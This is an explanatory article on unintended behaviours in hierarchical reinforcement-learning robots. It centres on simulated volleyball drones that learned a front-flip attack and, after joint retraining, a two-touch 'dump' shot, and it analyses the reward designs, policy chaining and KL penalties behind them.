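# Unintended behaviours in robots that chain separately learned skills

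## How robot skills are learned separately and chained

Engineers often build a robot's control software from several skills, each a small neural network with one limited job, such as walking, hitting a ball or hovering in place. Another component, the high-level policy, selects which skill runs at each moment, and the whole system is called a hierarchical policy. Such systems now control simulated athletes, walking machines and robot arms, and they sometimes behave in ways that nobody designed. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated teams of three drones that play volleyball across a net. During training, one of the drones' skills came to include a somersault into the ball that no one had asked for.

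### Reinforcement learning, and why engineers split long tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error against a numerical score. At each time step the controller receives a description of the state (the robot's position and speed, say, and where the ball is) and picks an action, such as how hard to drive each rotor. It gets back a number, the reward, together with the next state. A policy is the function that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

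G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. The designers write the reward but leave the behaviour to be learned in training. The trained policy therefore includes behaviours that raised the return and many that had no effect on it.

Long tasks are hard to learn this way. A rally in the volleyball simulation lasts up to 15 seconds, and each drone receives 50 commands a second, or 750 in a full-length rally. The reward for the whole game is one point for winning, minus one point for losing, and a bonus when a racket touches the ball, so nearly all of those commands earn nothing. Researchers call such a reward sparse. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Zhang and colleagues used, a reward at the end of a full-length rally counts for about 2 percent of its full value at the start. Early in training, a drone also has little to learn from, because it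 drives its rotors at random and seldom hits the ball.

Splitting the task eases each of these difficulties. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, groups the benefits under exploration, credit assignment and transfer. A robot explores better when it tries whole manoeuvres instead of single movements, and when it can aim at subgoals nearer than the final goal. Credit assignment, which means working out which decisions caused a result, is easier with a handful of decisions than with hundreds. Transfer means reusing a skill in other tasks. For example, a robot can use a door-opening skill in any task that involves a door.

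Engineers also have practical reasons to train skills separately. A single policy needs one reward that covers balance, progress and safety, and Gigliotti, Maiorana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* that weighing those terms against each other is a problem. Adding a new ability also means retraining the whole policy from scratch. Engineers can train a narrow skill quickly and test it on its own.

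However, a robot restricted to a fixed set of skills may be unable to carry out the best possible policy, even though that policy can always be written as a sequence of elementary actions. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle, which a rigid door-opening skill cannot perform. Finding a good way to divide the task can also take more data and computing time than solving it whole.

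### Skills as options

The standard formal description of a skill comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the step-by-step model of state, action and reward given above). They call a skill an option and define it by three components:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option is available;
- a policy π, which chooses actions while the option runs;
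- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

One example is an option for opening a door. Its initiation set contains only states in which a door is present, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and its termination condition is met when the door is open. Similarly, a designer might define an option for docking a mobile robot with its battery charger only for states where the charger is in sight. A high-level policy, called the policy over options, picks a new option each time the last one ends.

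Two skills from drone volleyball show how chaining works. When the setting drone touches the ball, the high-level policy assigns a teammate a skill called Attack and a direction, left or right. The Attack network takes in 36 numbers fifty times a second, including the drone's rotation, its speed, and the ball's position and velocity, and outputs a thrust for each rotor. The handoff happens when the racket hits the ball, which ends Attack and starts a skill called Hover. Hover takes in 26 numbers, none of them about the ball, and is meant to bring the drone upright and steady at a fixed point. It has to start from whatever tilt, speed and spin the hit has left. Once steady, the drone is ready for its next task, but if Hover cannot recover from that starting state, the drone may fall to the floor and lose the rally for its team.

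In Sutton and colleagues' formalism, the robot skips option b if option a ends in a state outside b's initiation set. Working systems often lack this check, and Klissarov and colleagues note that many papers assume a skill can start anywhere. The initiation set originally meant the states where a skill is allowed to start, but later work on chains uses the term for the states from which the skill can be expected to succeed. The later meaning is more useful for robots, because a high-level policy may be allowed to call a skill in a state where it fails.

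A single ordinary policy chooses its action from the current state alone. When a hierarchical policy chains skills, its action also depends on which skill is running, so the current state may not be enough to predict what the robot will do. Two drones with the same position, speed and tilt may act quite differently if one is finishing an Attack and the other is settling into a Hover.

### Switching and blending

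The volleyball system combines skills by switching: exactly one skill controls each drone at a time. The alternative is blending, in which several skills act together and a further component sets how much each contributes. Gigliotti and colleagues (who call switching "bridging" when a short connecting behaviour covers the handoff) built a blend of walking and kicking for a humanoid robot. Each skill proposes, for each joint, a bell curve of possible commands with mean μ and spread σ. With weights w that add up to 1, the mean of the combined command is

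μ = Σ(wμ/σ) / Σ(w/σ),

so a skill pulls harder on a joint when its weight is large or its spread is narrow. The weights began at about 0.98 for walking and 0.02 for kicking. In training, the network that sets them came to favour the kick only near the ball, although no one had written that as a rule. (It did receive the distance to the ball as an input.)

When a robot switches between skills, the risk is concentrated at the handoff. Blending skills avoids an abrupt handoff, but two skills that drive the same joints can combine into a command that neither would have produced alone, and the blend may not work well even if each skill does.

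### Where a skill's training starts

Whether a handoff works depends heavily on the states in which the incoming skill began its training. Zhang and colleagues chose these states in several ways. They trained GoTo, which flies a drone to a given spot, from random positions toward random targets. For Set, the second touch of a volleyball sequence, they drew the ball's starting state from a bell curve meant to resemble a teammate's pass. For most of the other skills they used policy chaining, in which they ran the already trained preceding skills in simulation and started the new skill from the resulting states. Attack practised on balls put up by a trained Set, and Hover started from the state a drone was in after hitting the ball. Because different hits leave a drone in different states, the team trained five versions of Hover, all with the same reward.

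An experiment on policy chaining compared an Attack skill followed by a separately trained Hover skill with a single network that learned both from the combined rewards. Both learned to attack about equally well, but only the chained pair learned to hover afterwards. This is good evidence for splitting the task into two skills, but weaker evidence for the choice of starting states, because the experiment didn't test a separate Hover skill that was trained from random starts and then had to follow Attack.

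Random starts can be enough when they are broad. In the kicking experiment of Gigliotti and colleagues, the humanoid went back to walking after a kick without special recovery training, because the walking skill had trained under conditions varied enough to cover states like those after a kick. The kick had been trained only from a standing start, and in a variant that switched between the skills, calling it mid-stride produced a visible break in the motion. The group provides videos but no success counts, so these cases show how a handoff can succeed or fail, but not how often.

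Policy chaining works forwards from the first skill. Building a chain of learned skills backwards from the goal goes back to *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining* (Konidaris and Barto, 2009). Roboticists had already arranged controllers so that each one brought the robot to a state where another could take over, but they usually had the controllers and knew their working ranges in advance. Konidaris and Barto's software learns both. It first learns a skill that reaches the goal, then uses that skill's successes and failures to estimate the states from which the skill works, called its initiation set. This estimated set becomes the target for a new skill, and the process repeats until the chain reaches the starting position.

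Konidaris and Barto tested skill chaining on a simulated pinball table, where the task is to steer a ball past obstacles into a hole. Averaged over 100 runs, learners with skill chaining were well ahead of learners without skills by the fiftieth attempt, and by the 250th they found good solutions consistently. Learners given finished skills at the start did well almost immediately, which suggests that the skills themselves caused the improvement. The software could also skip links in the chain. In one solution, it ignored a learned skill at the start of the route and used elementary actions instead. So even in this early system, the order in which the skills were built did not determine the order in which they would run.

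The order in which skills are trained determines which one has to adapt. In backward chaining, the last skill is trained first, and each earlier skill is then trained to leave the robot in a state that suits the next one. In forward chaining, the earlier skill is finished first, so the later one must learn to start from whatever state the robot is left in. An odd way of hitting the ball can therefore survive forward chaining, as long as a Hover skill can be trained to recover from the result.

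Designers must also decide whether to keep a skill frozen, with its network fixed, while the rest of the system trains. Gigliotti and colleagues favour freezing because tests of a skill in isolation then still describe the network in use, and new skills can be added without disturbing the old ones. Retraining the skills together can make them fit each other better, but it loses these advantages. The volleyball project first trained the high-level policy over frozen skills and later updated the skills as well. With frozen skills, any new behaviour must come from the order in which they run, the parameters they receive or the states they start in. Retraining can also change a skill so much that its name no longer describes what it does.

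### What counts as unintended

Robotics papers usually call undesigned behaviour "emergent", a term that has long been used rather loosely. *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) proposes a test with three conditions to make the term more precise. The design condition requires that someone built the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language. The observation condition requires that an observer who fully knows that design describes the system's overall behaviour in another language. The surprise condition requires that the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to this observer. For the volleyball drones, the design language consists of reward terms and rotor thrusts, while "somersault" belongs to the observer's language.

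A wall-following robot shows how strict the test can be. It had only two simple behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls. The AI researcher Luc Steels had called its wall-following emergent because nothing in the robot measured an even distance to the wall. Ronald and colleagues disagreed, because anyone who knows the two behaviours can readily work out the result. They also judged that simulated flocks of birds, a clear case of emergence in 1987, might no longer pass, because computer graphics had made the technique familiar. Whether a behaviour counts as emergent therefore depends on who observes it and when. Ronald and colleagues suggest that researchers write down what they expect before they look. Without such a record, readers have to take the researchers' surprise on trust.

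Unintended behaviour here means behaviour that no designer planned or described. It overlaps with emergent behaviour, but the two are not the same. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagine a litter-collecting robot whose controller comes from simulated evolution. Its behaviour is intended, because it does the job its makers wanted, but also emergent, because they cannot explain how it does it. A robot that stumbles because its kick was called in mid-stride shows unintended behaviour that is not emergent, since the stumble would not surprise anyone who knows how the kick was trained. Neither term implies harm. Ronald and Sipper write that emergent behaviours may "escape, frustrate or sometimes, serendipitously, exceed" what the designer had in mind.

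How an unintended behaviour relates to the reward matters a great deal, though reports tend to group all such behaviours together. Some are rewarded even though nobody designed them. The drones' somersault is one example, since it leads to a faster hit. Training tends to preserve behaviours of this kind, so designers who dislike them have to change the reward.

Other behaviour is undesigned and has no effect on the reward. The reward for Hover depends on the drone's position, on staying upright and on not spinning, but not on which way the drone faces. A drone that always came to rest facing the side of the court would score as well as one that faced the net. Because the reward favours neither direction, the habit could differ between training runs, and it would be harmless until someone fitted a forward-facing camera.

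Chaining skills can also produce behaviour that is undesigned and harmful. Gigliotti and colleagues describe a wheeled robot with two skills, a fast straight-line drive and a tight, slow turn. Each is safe at the speed at which it was trained, but if the turn takes over while the robot is still at cruising speed, the robot rolls over. Testing either skill alone, under its own training conditions, would not have revealed the problem. The group chose this pair of skills to isolate one cause of failed handoffs, so the example demonstrates the mechanism but does not indicate how common it is.

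These labels depend on which reward is used to judge the behaviour. A hard, tumbling hit may score well under the reward for Attack but leave the drone in a spin from which Hover cannot recover, so that the drone loses the rally through behaviour that Attack's training encouraged.

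## The drone that learned a front-flip attack

While Zhang and colleagues were training the Attack skill and the Hover skill that follows it for their drone volleyball project, the attacking drone began to somersault forwards as it struck the ball. It hit the ball hard and recovered from the flip. The team had not explicitly rewarded flipping. They attribute the flip to policy chaining, but the rewards for Attack could also explain it, and nobody has published the experiments that would decide between the two explanations.

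### The game and its seven skills

The game runs in a physics simulator that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VolleyBots*, an earlier paper from the same group at Tsinghua University. Two teams of three drones face each other on a court 12 metres long and 6 metres wide, across a net at the official height of 2.43 metres. Each drone has four rotors and carries a flat, round racket with a radius of 20 centimetres, which faces upwards when the drone is level. The ball weighs 5 grams and keeps 80 percent of its speed when it bounces straight off a stationary racket.

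A team may hit the ball up to three times to get it over the net, and no drone may hit it twice in a row. A team loses the rally if the ball lands on its side, or if its last hit goes into the net or out of court. It also loses if one of its drones flies across the net or drops below a minimum height, which counts as hitting the ground.

Zhang and colleagues divided the drones' work into seven skills:

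| Skill | Job | Instruction from the high-level policy | What it practised on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | Hit the ball to a point on the opponents' court | Target point | A falling ball |
| Receive | Send the opponents' serve to the setter | None | Balls from a trained Serve |
| Pass | Send the opponents' attack to the setter | Side of the attack, left or right | Balls from a trained Set and Attack |
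| Set | Place the ball for the attacker | None | Balls drawn from a bell curve |
| Attack | Strike the ball into the opponents' court | Direction, left or right | Balls from a trained Set |
| Hover | Steady the drone after a hit | Which skill has just run | States left by the five hitting skills |
| GoTo | Fly to a given point | Target point | Random starts and targets |

The high-level policy makes a new choice only when a racket touches the ball or the ball crosses the net. In between, a drone's current skill sets each rotor's thrust directly. Xu and colleagues had compared this direct control with a scheme in which the network outputs a total thrust and three rates of rotation. When they tested how far a drone could hit a ball, their best learning algorithm averaged 11.4 metres with direct control and 10.5 metres with the other scheme. Zhang and colleagues chose direct control for its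 agility. It also lets the network spin the drone as fast as the rotors allow.

### Training Attack before Hover

The drone learned Attack using balls that a teammate put up with an already trained Set skill. The largest reward for Set, up to 400 points, was for a ball that peaked above 3 metres, so the drone probably practised Attack on high balls that gave it time to get into position. Zhang and colleagues mention no defenders in this part of the training. The score for Attack depended on how and where the ball landed, not on whether an opponent could have returned it.

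The Hover skill trained next, practising recovery from the finished Attack skill's hits. Each skill trained for a billion time steps, spread over 4,096 parallel simulations. At 50 steps a second, that is about 230 days of flight, which gave ample opportunity to come across an unusual manoeuvre by trial and error.

Pass also has to adapt to an odd hitting style in Attack, because it trains by returning the opponents' attacks.

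The evidence for the flip is one paragraph in an appendix and six still frames of a single attack, from the start of the somersault to its end. Zhang and colleagues call the manoeuvre particularly challenging for a drone because it requires precise timing, rapid changes of orientation and tight control of thrust. They write that policy chaining "naturally promotes the emergence of aggressive, high-performance behaviors" by combining simpler skills. They also say that the flip gives the ball extra downward and forward momentum, so it travels faster. That could explain why the flip persisted in training once a drone had found it by chance, and this explanation doesn't depend on chaining.

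### Why tipping over makes a faster shot

Simple mechanics support the claim about speed. If friction is ignored, a racket changes the ball's velocity only along the direction in which its face points. Rearranging the formula that Xu and colleagues use for a simulated opponent's racket gives

v′ = (1 + e)u − ev

Here v and v′ are the ball's velocities along that direction before and after the hit, u is the racket's velocity along it, and e is the bounciness of the contact, which is 0.8. The formula assumes the racket is much heavier than the ball, which is reasonable for a drone and a 5-gram ball. Each extra metre per second of racket speed adds 1.8 metres per second to the ball.

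Zhang and colleagues report no speeds or angles, but an invented example shows what a fast attack requires. Suppose the drone meets the ball 3.5 metres above the floor and 2 metres behind the net, where Xu and colleagues stationed the attacker in an earlier spiking drill. The ball is falling at 4 metres per second. A good attack might send it forwards at 12 metres per second while it keeps falling at 4, so that it clears the net and lands about 4.4 metres beyond it. Because this hit changes only the ball's forward speed, the racket's face must be vertical, so the drone must have pitched forward by 90 degrees. The racket must also be moving forwards at about 6.7 metres per second.

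A harder shot needs even more tilt. A ball that leaves the racket at 20 metres per second forwards must also be moving downwards at about 7 metres per second, or it will fly past the back line. The racket must push the ball down as well as forwards, so the drone has to tip slightly past vertical.

The drone's spin can also add speed to the ball. If the drone is turning at 10 radians per second, or about one and a half turns a second, the edge of the racket that swings towards the ball moves 2 metres per second faster than the centre. A ball struck at that edge leaves up to 3.6 metres per second faster than one struck at the centre, which gains no speed from the spin.

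These calculations explain why a drone would tip to about 90 degrees, but not why it would continue through the remaining 270 instead of pitching back after the hit. If it is already turning quickly, continuing may be easier than stopping and reversing, though no published measurement shows whether this happens. If the drone is near vertical when it makes contact, most of the somersault takes place after the hit, when Hover is in control. The Attack network would then produce only the first part of the flip, and the Hover network the rest.

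### What the rewards allow and encourage

A drone can rotate in three ways. Yaw turns it left or right like a compass needle, roll tips it sideways, and pitch tips it forwards or backwards. A front flip is a rotation in pitch. Zhang and colleagues list penalties for excessive yaw and roll in Attack, but none for pitch. Leaving pitch free makes sense, because a drone facing the net has to pitch forward to fly towards it or to aim its racket across it.

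The missing penalty cannot explain the flip by itself, because none of the five hitting skills has a penalty for pitch. They differ in what else they reward:

| Skill | Rotation penalties | Rewards for the ball's flight | Maximum penalty for hitting the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | Roll, yaw | Near its target, high peak, lands in the opponents' court | 0.1 |
| Receive | Roll, yaw | Towards the setter, high peak | 100 |
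| Pass | Roll, yaw | Towards the setter, high peak | 100 |
| Set | Yaw | Towards the attacker, high peak | 10 |
| Attack | Roll, yaw | Near its target, moving downwards, fast on landing | 10 |

Four of the skills earn points when the ball rises above 3 metres, and a drone can hit it that high only with its racket facing mostly upwards. The exception is Attack, which earns a bonus of 150 points when the ball moves downwards after the hit, plus a reward, with no upper limit, that increases with the ball's speed when it reaches the ground.

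On its own, the landing-speed reward would not favour a downward hit, because without air resistance a ball struck upwards regains its speed on the way down and lands just as fast. But Attack also earns up to 150 points for a ball that comes down near its target, and 10 for one that lands in the opponents' court. Together with the downward bonus, these rewards favour low, fast shots over high, fast ones. To hit a low, fast shot, the drone must tip steeply. Attack is also rewarded for hitting the ball from high up, where the drone has more time to recover.

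On this reading, the rewards made the flip worthwhile and no pitch penalty discouraged it. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues describing a flip only in Attack. But the explanation is an inference from their reward lists, and they don't make it themselves.

The penalties for roll and yaw might apply to the flip after all, which would weaken the inference. Software often stores orientation as three angles and keeps pitch between −90 and 90 degrees. Under that convention, a drone that has pitched forward by 100 degrees has a recorded roll and yaw of 180 degrees each. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they calculate the angles. Even if they use this convention, both penalties apply only before the hit, so they would reduce the drone's reward only if it pitched past vertical before touching the ball.

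A more obvious objection is that Attack is penalised for hitting the ground, which discourages reckless manoeuvres. But the penalty is only 10 points, a tenth of the one in Receive and Pass, while the bonus for a downward ball is 150. The penalty's timing also matters, because Attack's control of the drone officially ends at the hit. Several of Attack's rewards depend on the ball's landing, so the simulation must have kept running afterwards. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which network flew the drone then, before the matching Hover skill existed.

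If Attack's own network kept control, the penalty could have trained it to recover a little. But in the invented 12-metre-per-second shot above, the ball lands about 0.5 seconds after the hit. A drone falling from 3.5 metres would take more than 0.8 seconds to reach the floor. If each practice run ended when the ball landed, a fast attacker would usually have avoided the penalty even while tumbling.

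Hover, by contrast, can earn up to 3 points each at every time step for being near its assigned position, being upright and not spinning, but it earns nothing for hitting the ball. So Attack could be rewarded for a violent hit while Hover, which was trained separately, dealt with most of the consequences. This division matters for chained skills in general.

The group's earlier spiking drills, reported by Xu and colleagues, provide a rough comparison. One drone set the ball and another spiked it downwards. The two drones trained together, without policy chaining. The reward for the ball's downward speed also had no upper limit, and the listed penalties did not cover pitch, roll or yaw. The best algorithm scored 0.99 out of 1 for success in the easier drill, but Xu and colleagues describe no flip.

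That counts somewhat against the idea that the rewards are enough to produce a flip. The drills also required the attacker to stay within half a metre of a fixed point, which left little room to build up speed. And a flip could have gone unreported, since nobody was looking for one.

Chaining may have contributed in a more limited way than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Because the team trained Hover after Attack, Hover's ability to recover cannot have influenced how Attack learned to hit. During Attack's training, chaining provided a skilled setter and a steady supply of playable balls, which would make any precisely timed hit easier to learn. It also let Hover later practise recovering from the states in which Attack leaves the drone. Without that practice, the drone might have crashed after the flip.

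### Two skills compared with one network

The project's only direct test of chaining is the comparison described earlier. A single network trained on the combined Attack and Hover rewards attacked about as well as the chained pair but did not learn to hover afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that chaining makes exploration easier because it breaks a complex behaviour into parts. This is plausible, since a single network gets no useful practice at recovering from a hit until it can hit the ball, and the states it must recover from change whenever its hitting style does. The chained Hover skill was trained after Attack was finished and no longer changing.

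The comparison would be much more informative about the flip if the team had reported whether the single network also flipped. The similar attack results fit poorly with the claim that chaining promotes more aggressive attacks. A flip that makes the ball faster should raise the landing-speed reward, so a network that flips should outscore one that doesn't.

The similar results have several possible explanations. Both networks may have flipped, with the single one unable to recover. In that case, the rewards would be the main cause of the flip, and chaining would explain only the recovery. The flip may instead have added too little reward to show up in the comparison, or neither network may have flipped in those runs. A few videos of the single network attacking would narrow down the explanations.

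Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the trained drone flips, so the six frames could show its usual attack or a rare one. They averaged their match results over three random seeds, the numbers that set the chance events in a training run, but don't say how many of the seeds produced a flip. They don't compare the ball's speed with and without a flip. They later retrained Attack together with the high-level policy, but don't report whether the drone still flipped afterward.

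Two further training runs would test the reward explanation. The first would add a penalty for excessive pitch to Attack. If the flip disappeared and the ball became slower, the designers would know that the freedom to pitch mattered and how much speed is lost without it. The second would leave pitch free but cap the reward for landing speed. If the drone still flipped, the reward for ever faster shots could not be the whole cause. Each run would need to be repeated with several seeds, because a manoeuvre that is discovered by luck may not appear every time, whatever the reward.

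### Trials on real drones

The flip has been performed only in simulation. On physical drones, Zhang and colleagues tested individual skills such as Serve, along with a solo exercise in which one drone repeatedly bumps a ball upwards. The drone made 29 consecutive bumps with no training outside the simulator. It carried a 60-gram badminton racket and hit a 47-gram ball, more than nine times as heavy as the simulated one. A camera system tracked both the drone and the ball.

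These trials show that some of the skills work outside the simulator, but neither task involves turning a drone over. The team says that the method is not yet sufficient for a full match on real drones, and that the simulator does not fully reproduce sensor noise and hardware delays.

The group's later hardware work has not returned to the flip. *JuggleRL* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a single drone to juggle a ball. Over ten trials, it averaged 311 hits, with a best run of 462, while a conventional planning method averaged 3.1. The rewards were very different from Attack's. The drone was rewarded mainly for hitting the ball within a set range of heights and sending it up to another set range, with extra points for smooth commands but none for ball speed itself.

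In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one drone chase another and completed ten real flights without a crash. Their measurements suggest that a flip would be difficult on hardware. In their model of the real drones, a change in thrust takes effect about 45 milliseconds after the command. A drone turning at 10 radians per second rotates by roughly 26 degrees in that time, enough to send a ball in the wrong direction unless the network has learned to allow for the delay. The networks flying their own drones could request only 3 radians per second at most, so a full somersault would take more than two seconds.

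## A volleyball "dump" shot after skills and strategy were trained together

Later in the same project, after Zhang and colleagues had trained the skills and the high-level policy together, the setting drone sometimes sent the ball straight over the net instead of to the attacker, though nobody had asked for this. Volleyball players call this a dump shot. Unlike the front flip, which was an unplanned way of doing the job Attack was rewarded for, the dump shot was a different job from the one Set had originally learned. Its cause is easier to identify than the flip's, because the team had replaced the reward under which Set learned to set.

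### From three touches to two

Training had three stages. In the first, each skill was trained separately under its own hand-written rewards. In the second, the skills were frozen, and the high-level policy learned to choose among them through self-play against earlier versions of itself. After this stage, every team used three touches: Pass, Set and Attack.

A two-touch attack required a change in Set itself, because the high-level policy had little alternative when the skills were frozen. Set takes no instruction, so the policy could call it but not aim it. The policy also had only three options for the setting drone, probably Set, Hover and GoTo, in which case it could not have commanded that drone to attack either.

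That change came in the third stage, which Zhang and colleagues call co-self-play because the skills and the high-level policy learn together in games. Six frames from one rally show the result. The opponents pass, set and attack. The defending team passes the ball to its setter, which knocks it over the net, and the opponents fail to return it. The high-level policy had also adapted, leaving out Attack and assigning Hover to the drone that would normally have attacked.

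That Hover may be a simple reaction to the dump rather than part of a plan. Attack normally starts when the high-level policy makes a new choice at the setter's touch. By then a dumped ball is already on its way over the net, and the policy's inputs include the ball's velocity, so it may have learned not to send an attacker after a ball that is leaving. Comparing the assignments made one event earlier, at the passer's touch, would help to settle this. If they differed between dumps and ordinary sets, the policy would be preparing for the dump in advance.

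### A new reward for an old skill

Zhang and colleagues had several reasons for dropping the hand-written rewards. Some of them stop making sense in a real game, where a ball that seems certain to land may still be intercepted. The old rewards also left little room for new behaviour, and rewriting them for every skill would have taken a lot of expert effort and could have introduced bias. So each skill received the high-level policy's reward instead, minus a penalty:

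r(skill) = r(team) − c × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The team reward consists of the result of the rally and the bonus for touching the ball. The second term discourages the skill π from drifting away from a reference policy π_ref, the original skill. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

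The sum runs over the possible actions a in state s, and becomes an integral for continuous commands such as rotor thrusts. The sum is zero when the two policies behave identically, and large when the new one often gives commands that the old one would almost never give. The coefficient c sets how heavily training penalises this difference.

As an invented example, suppose both policies choose each rotor's thrust from a bell curve of the same width, and the new average differs from the old by one standard deviation. Each rotor then adds 0.5 to the divergence at every time step, so four rotors add 2 per step, or 100 over a second of flight (50 steps). The penalty for that second is 0.01 points if c is 0.0001, but a whole point if c is 0.01, which is as much as losing the rally if the result counts for one point.

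A dump would have scored badly under Set's original reward, which favoured a high ball near the attacker. Under the team reward, where the ball goes matters only for how it affects the rally. The touch bonus slightly favours three touches, since a two-touch attack collects it only twice, but discounting favours winning the point sooner. If the third stage kept the discount factor of 0.995 used earlier, a point won one second sooner would be worth about 28 percent more. Skipping the last touch could save roughly that much time.

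The KL penalty doesn't rule out a dump, because it measures changes in the rotor commands, not where the ball goes. A small change in the commands can make a large difference to where the ball lands. For example, a ball might fall at 4 metres per second onto a racket that is 2 metres above the floor and moving at 2 metres per second in the direction it faces. If the drone is level, the frictionless bounce rule used earlier for the flip sends the ball straight up by about 2.4 metres. If the drone is tipped forward by 20 degrees, the ball lands about 5 metres ahead, which is a dump if the drone is 2 metres behind the net. A brief difference in thrust between the front and rear rotors is enough to produce this tilt.

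### One skill at a time

Joint training worked only under narrow conditions. Zhang and colleagues refined every skill except Serve and Receive, one at a time. For each, they copied the skill and the high-level policy, froze all the other skills, and trained the two copies together against the unchanged second-stage team. They saved a checkpoint, a snapshot of the networks, every 1,000 iterations up to 4,000 (about 131 million simulated time steps). If the best checkpoint won more than 70 percent of its games, they added the new skill to the pool and kept the old version. They then trained a new high-level policy from scratch to use the expanded pool.

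When they instead updated all the skills at once, the win rate against the second-stage team fell to nearly zero, while training one skill at a time produced checkpoints above 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to non-stationarity, meaning that each part learns while its training conditions keep changing. Klissarov and colleagues describe this as a basic difficulty of hierarchical systems, whose parts are usually defined in terms of one another. Here, Attack has to hit balls from a changing Set, which in turn depends on a changing Pass. A lost rally also lowers the reward for every skill involved, including those that worked properly.

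The size of the KL penalty mattered just as much, even with one skill training at a time:

| KL coefficient | Win rate against the second-stage team | Explanation by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slightly above zero | The reward is too sparse, so learning is very slow |
| 0.0001 | Some checkpoints above 50 percent | The penalty is moderate |
| 0.01 | Rapid collapse | The skill copies its old behaviour too rigidly, and errors accumulate |

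The explanations for the two failures are hard to reconcile with how the copies started. They began as exact duplicates of their opponents, so they should have won about half their games before any training. Slow learning would have kept them near 50 percent, and so would rigid copying, because they were copying the opponents' own behaviour. Training must therefore have damaged something that already worked in both cases.

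For the run without a penalty, forgetting is a better explanation. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found that further training often makes a network worse in situations it handled well before, if those situations don't come up early in the new training. Their experiments used video games, where standard techniques for retaining old knowledge reduced the problem. Something similar could happen in volleyball, because a few bad updates to Set would end rallies early and give the drones less practice at what comes later.

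Experiments on language models and robot models also support using the KL divergence to monitor this damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that how much a model forgets depends on the divergence between its new and original policies, measured on the new task. They also found that reinforcement learning tends towards solutions close to the original policy, and so forgets less than training on examples does. The near-zero win rate without a penalty suggests that this tendency is too weak to rely on when almost every time step gives no reward.

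The collapse at 0.01 is harder to explain. At that level the penalty could easily outweigh the game reward, as in the invented numbers above. Once the first updates have moved the skill away from its reference, every further second of play would then lower the total score, and losing quickly would be one way to limit the penalty. Rally lengths from the failed runs would show whether this happened. Zhang and colleagues tested only three coefficients, so it is also unclear how wide the workable range is, or whether dumps appear throughout it.

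A penalty tied to the original skill does not protect a newly learned one. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports this limitation in language models trained on mathematics and coding problems, where a fixed reference policy helped preserve existing abilities but was less effective at retaining successes acquired during training. In the volleyball project, the penalty pulls Set back towards setting, even if dumping wins more points. The pool keeps the new behaviour by storing the changed network as a separate frozen skill.

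### How much the dump contributed

After the third stage, the full system beat the second-stage system in 71.5 percent of games, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points over three random seeds. This figure probably overstates the full system's advantage, because its new high-level policy had trained against the second-stage system and could have learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

The dump may exploit such a weakness. The opponents' Pass skill was trained on balls from a trained Attack skill, and their high-level policy was trained only on three-touch play, so neither was trained to handle a ball that the setter sends over on the second touch. Human players dump to catch the defence off guard, and frozen opponents cannot adapt to it.

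Zhang and colleagues also used a tougher test, in which this kind of exploitation is less of a concern. They took ten checkpoints from separate training runs: three from the second stage, three from the third, and one from each of four methods without a hierarchy. They played all of them against each other and computed a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of opponents that no policy in the set can beat more than half the time. Such a mixture is useful when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because results against a single opponent are then a poor measure of overall strength. The second-stage system won 31.4 percent of its games against the mixture, and the third-stage system won 47.6 percent.

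This is reasonable evidence that the third stage produced a better team, but not that the dump made it better. Attack, Pass, Hover and GoTo were also candidates for retraining, and the high-level policy was new. Zhang and colleagues don't say how often their drones dumped the ball or how many points they won that way. Removing the new version of Set from the pool and retraining the high-level policy, or counting the rallies won on the second touch, would give a direct estimate of the dump's contribution. It would also be useful to compare the team with a second-stage system given the same amount of extra training, since that training alone may explain some of the improvement.

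Whether the dump was unintended depends on how broadly one defines the intention. Zhang and colleagues changed the reward partly so that advanced behaviour could emerge, and a dump is the sort of behaviour they hoped for, but they didn't describe this particular shot or reward it specifically. The dump is also less surprising than a somersault, because human setters dump the ball regularly and a reward for winning doesn't favour setting when something else works better.

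### Reading the high-level policy's choices

Engineers often hope that a hierarchy will make a robot easier to understand. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a navigating robot whose joint forces mean little to an observer, while a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" is easy to follow and to correct. They add that not every hierarchical system is this interpretable. The skill names help an observer only if they stay accurate, and retraining a skill on the team's reward removes the part of the specification that required "Set" to set the ball. Robot soccer researchers have also retrained their skills, so the issue isn't confined to drones.

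A log from the volleyball system might list "Set" for one drone and "Hover" for another. "Set" is the correct name of the network in control, but that drone may be dumping the ball rather than setting it. The pool contains both the old Set and any new version that passed the test. If the old one always sets and the new one always dumps, adding version numbers to the log would be enough to distinguish the two shots. But if the new version does both, the choice happens inside the skill and doesn't appear in the log.

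The Set skill receives the state of its own drone and of the ball, but nothing about the other five drones, so it cannot respond to a gap in the opponents' defence. If the dumps depend on where the opponents are, the high-level policy must be making the choice, because it is the only part that receives their positions. If the dumps depend only on how the ball arrives, Set could be making the choice alone.

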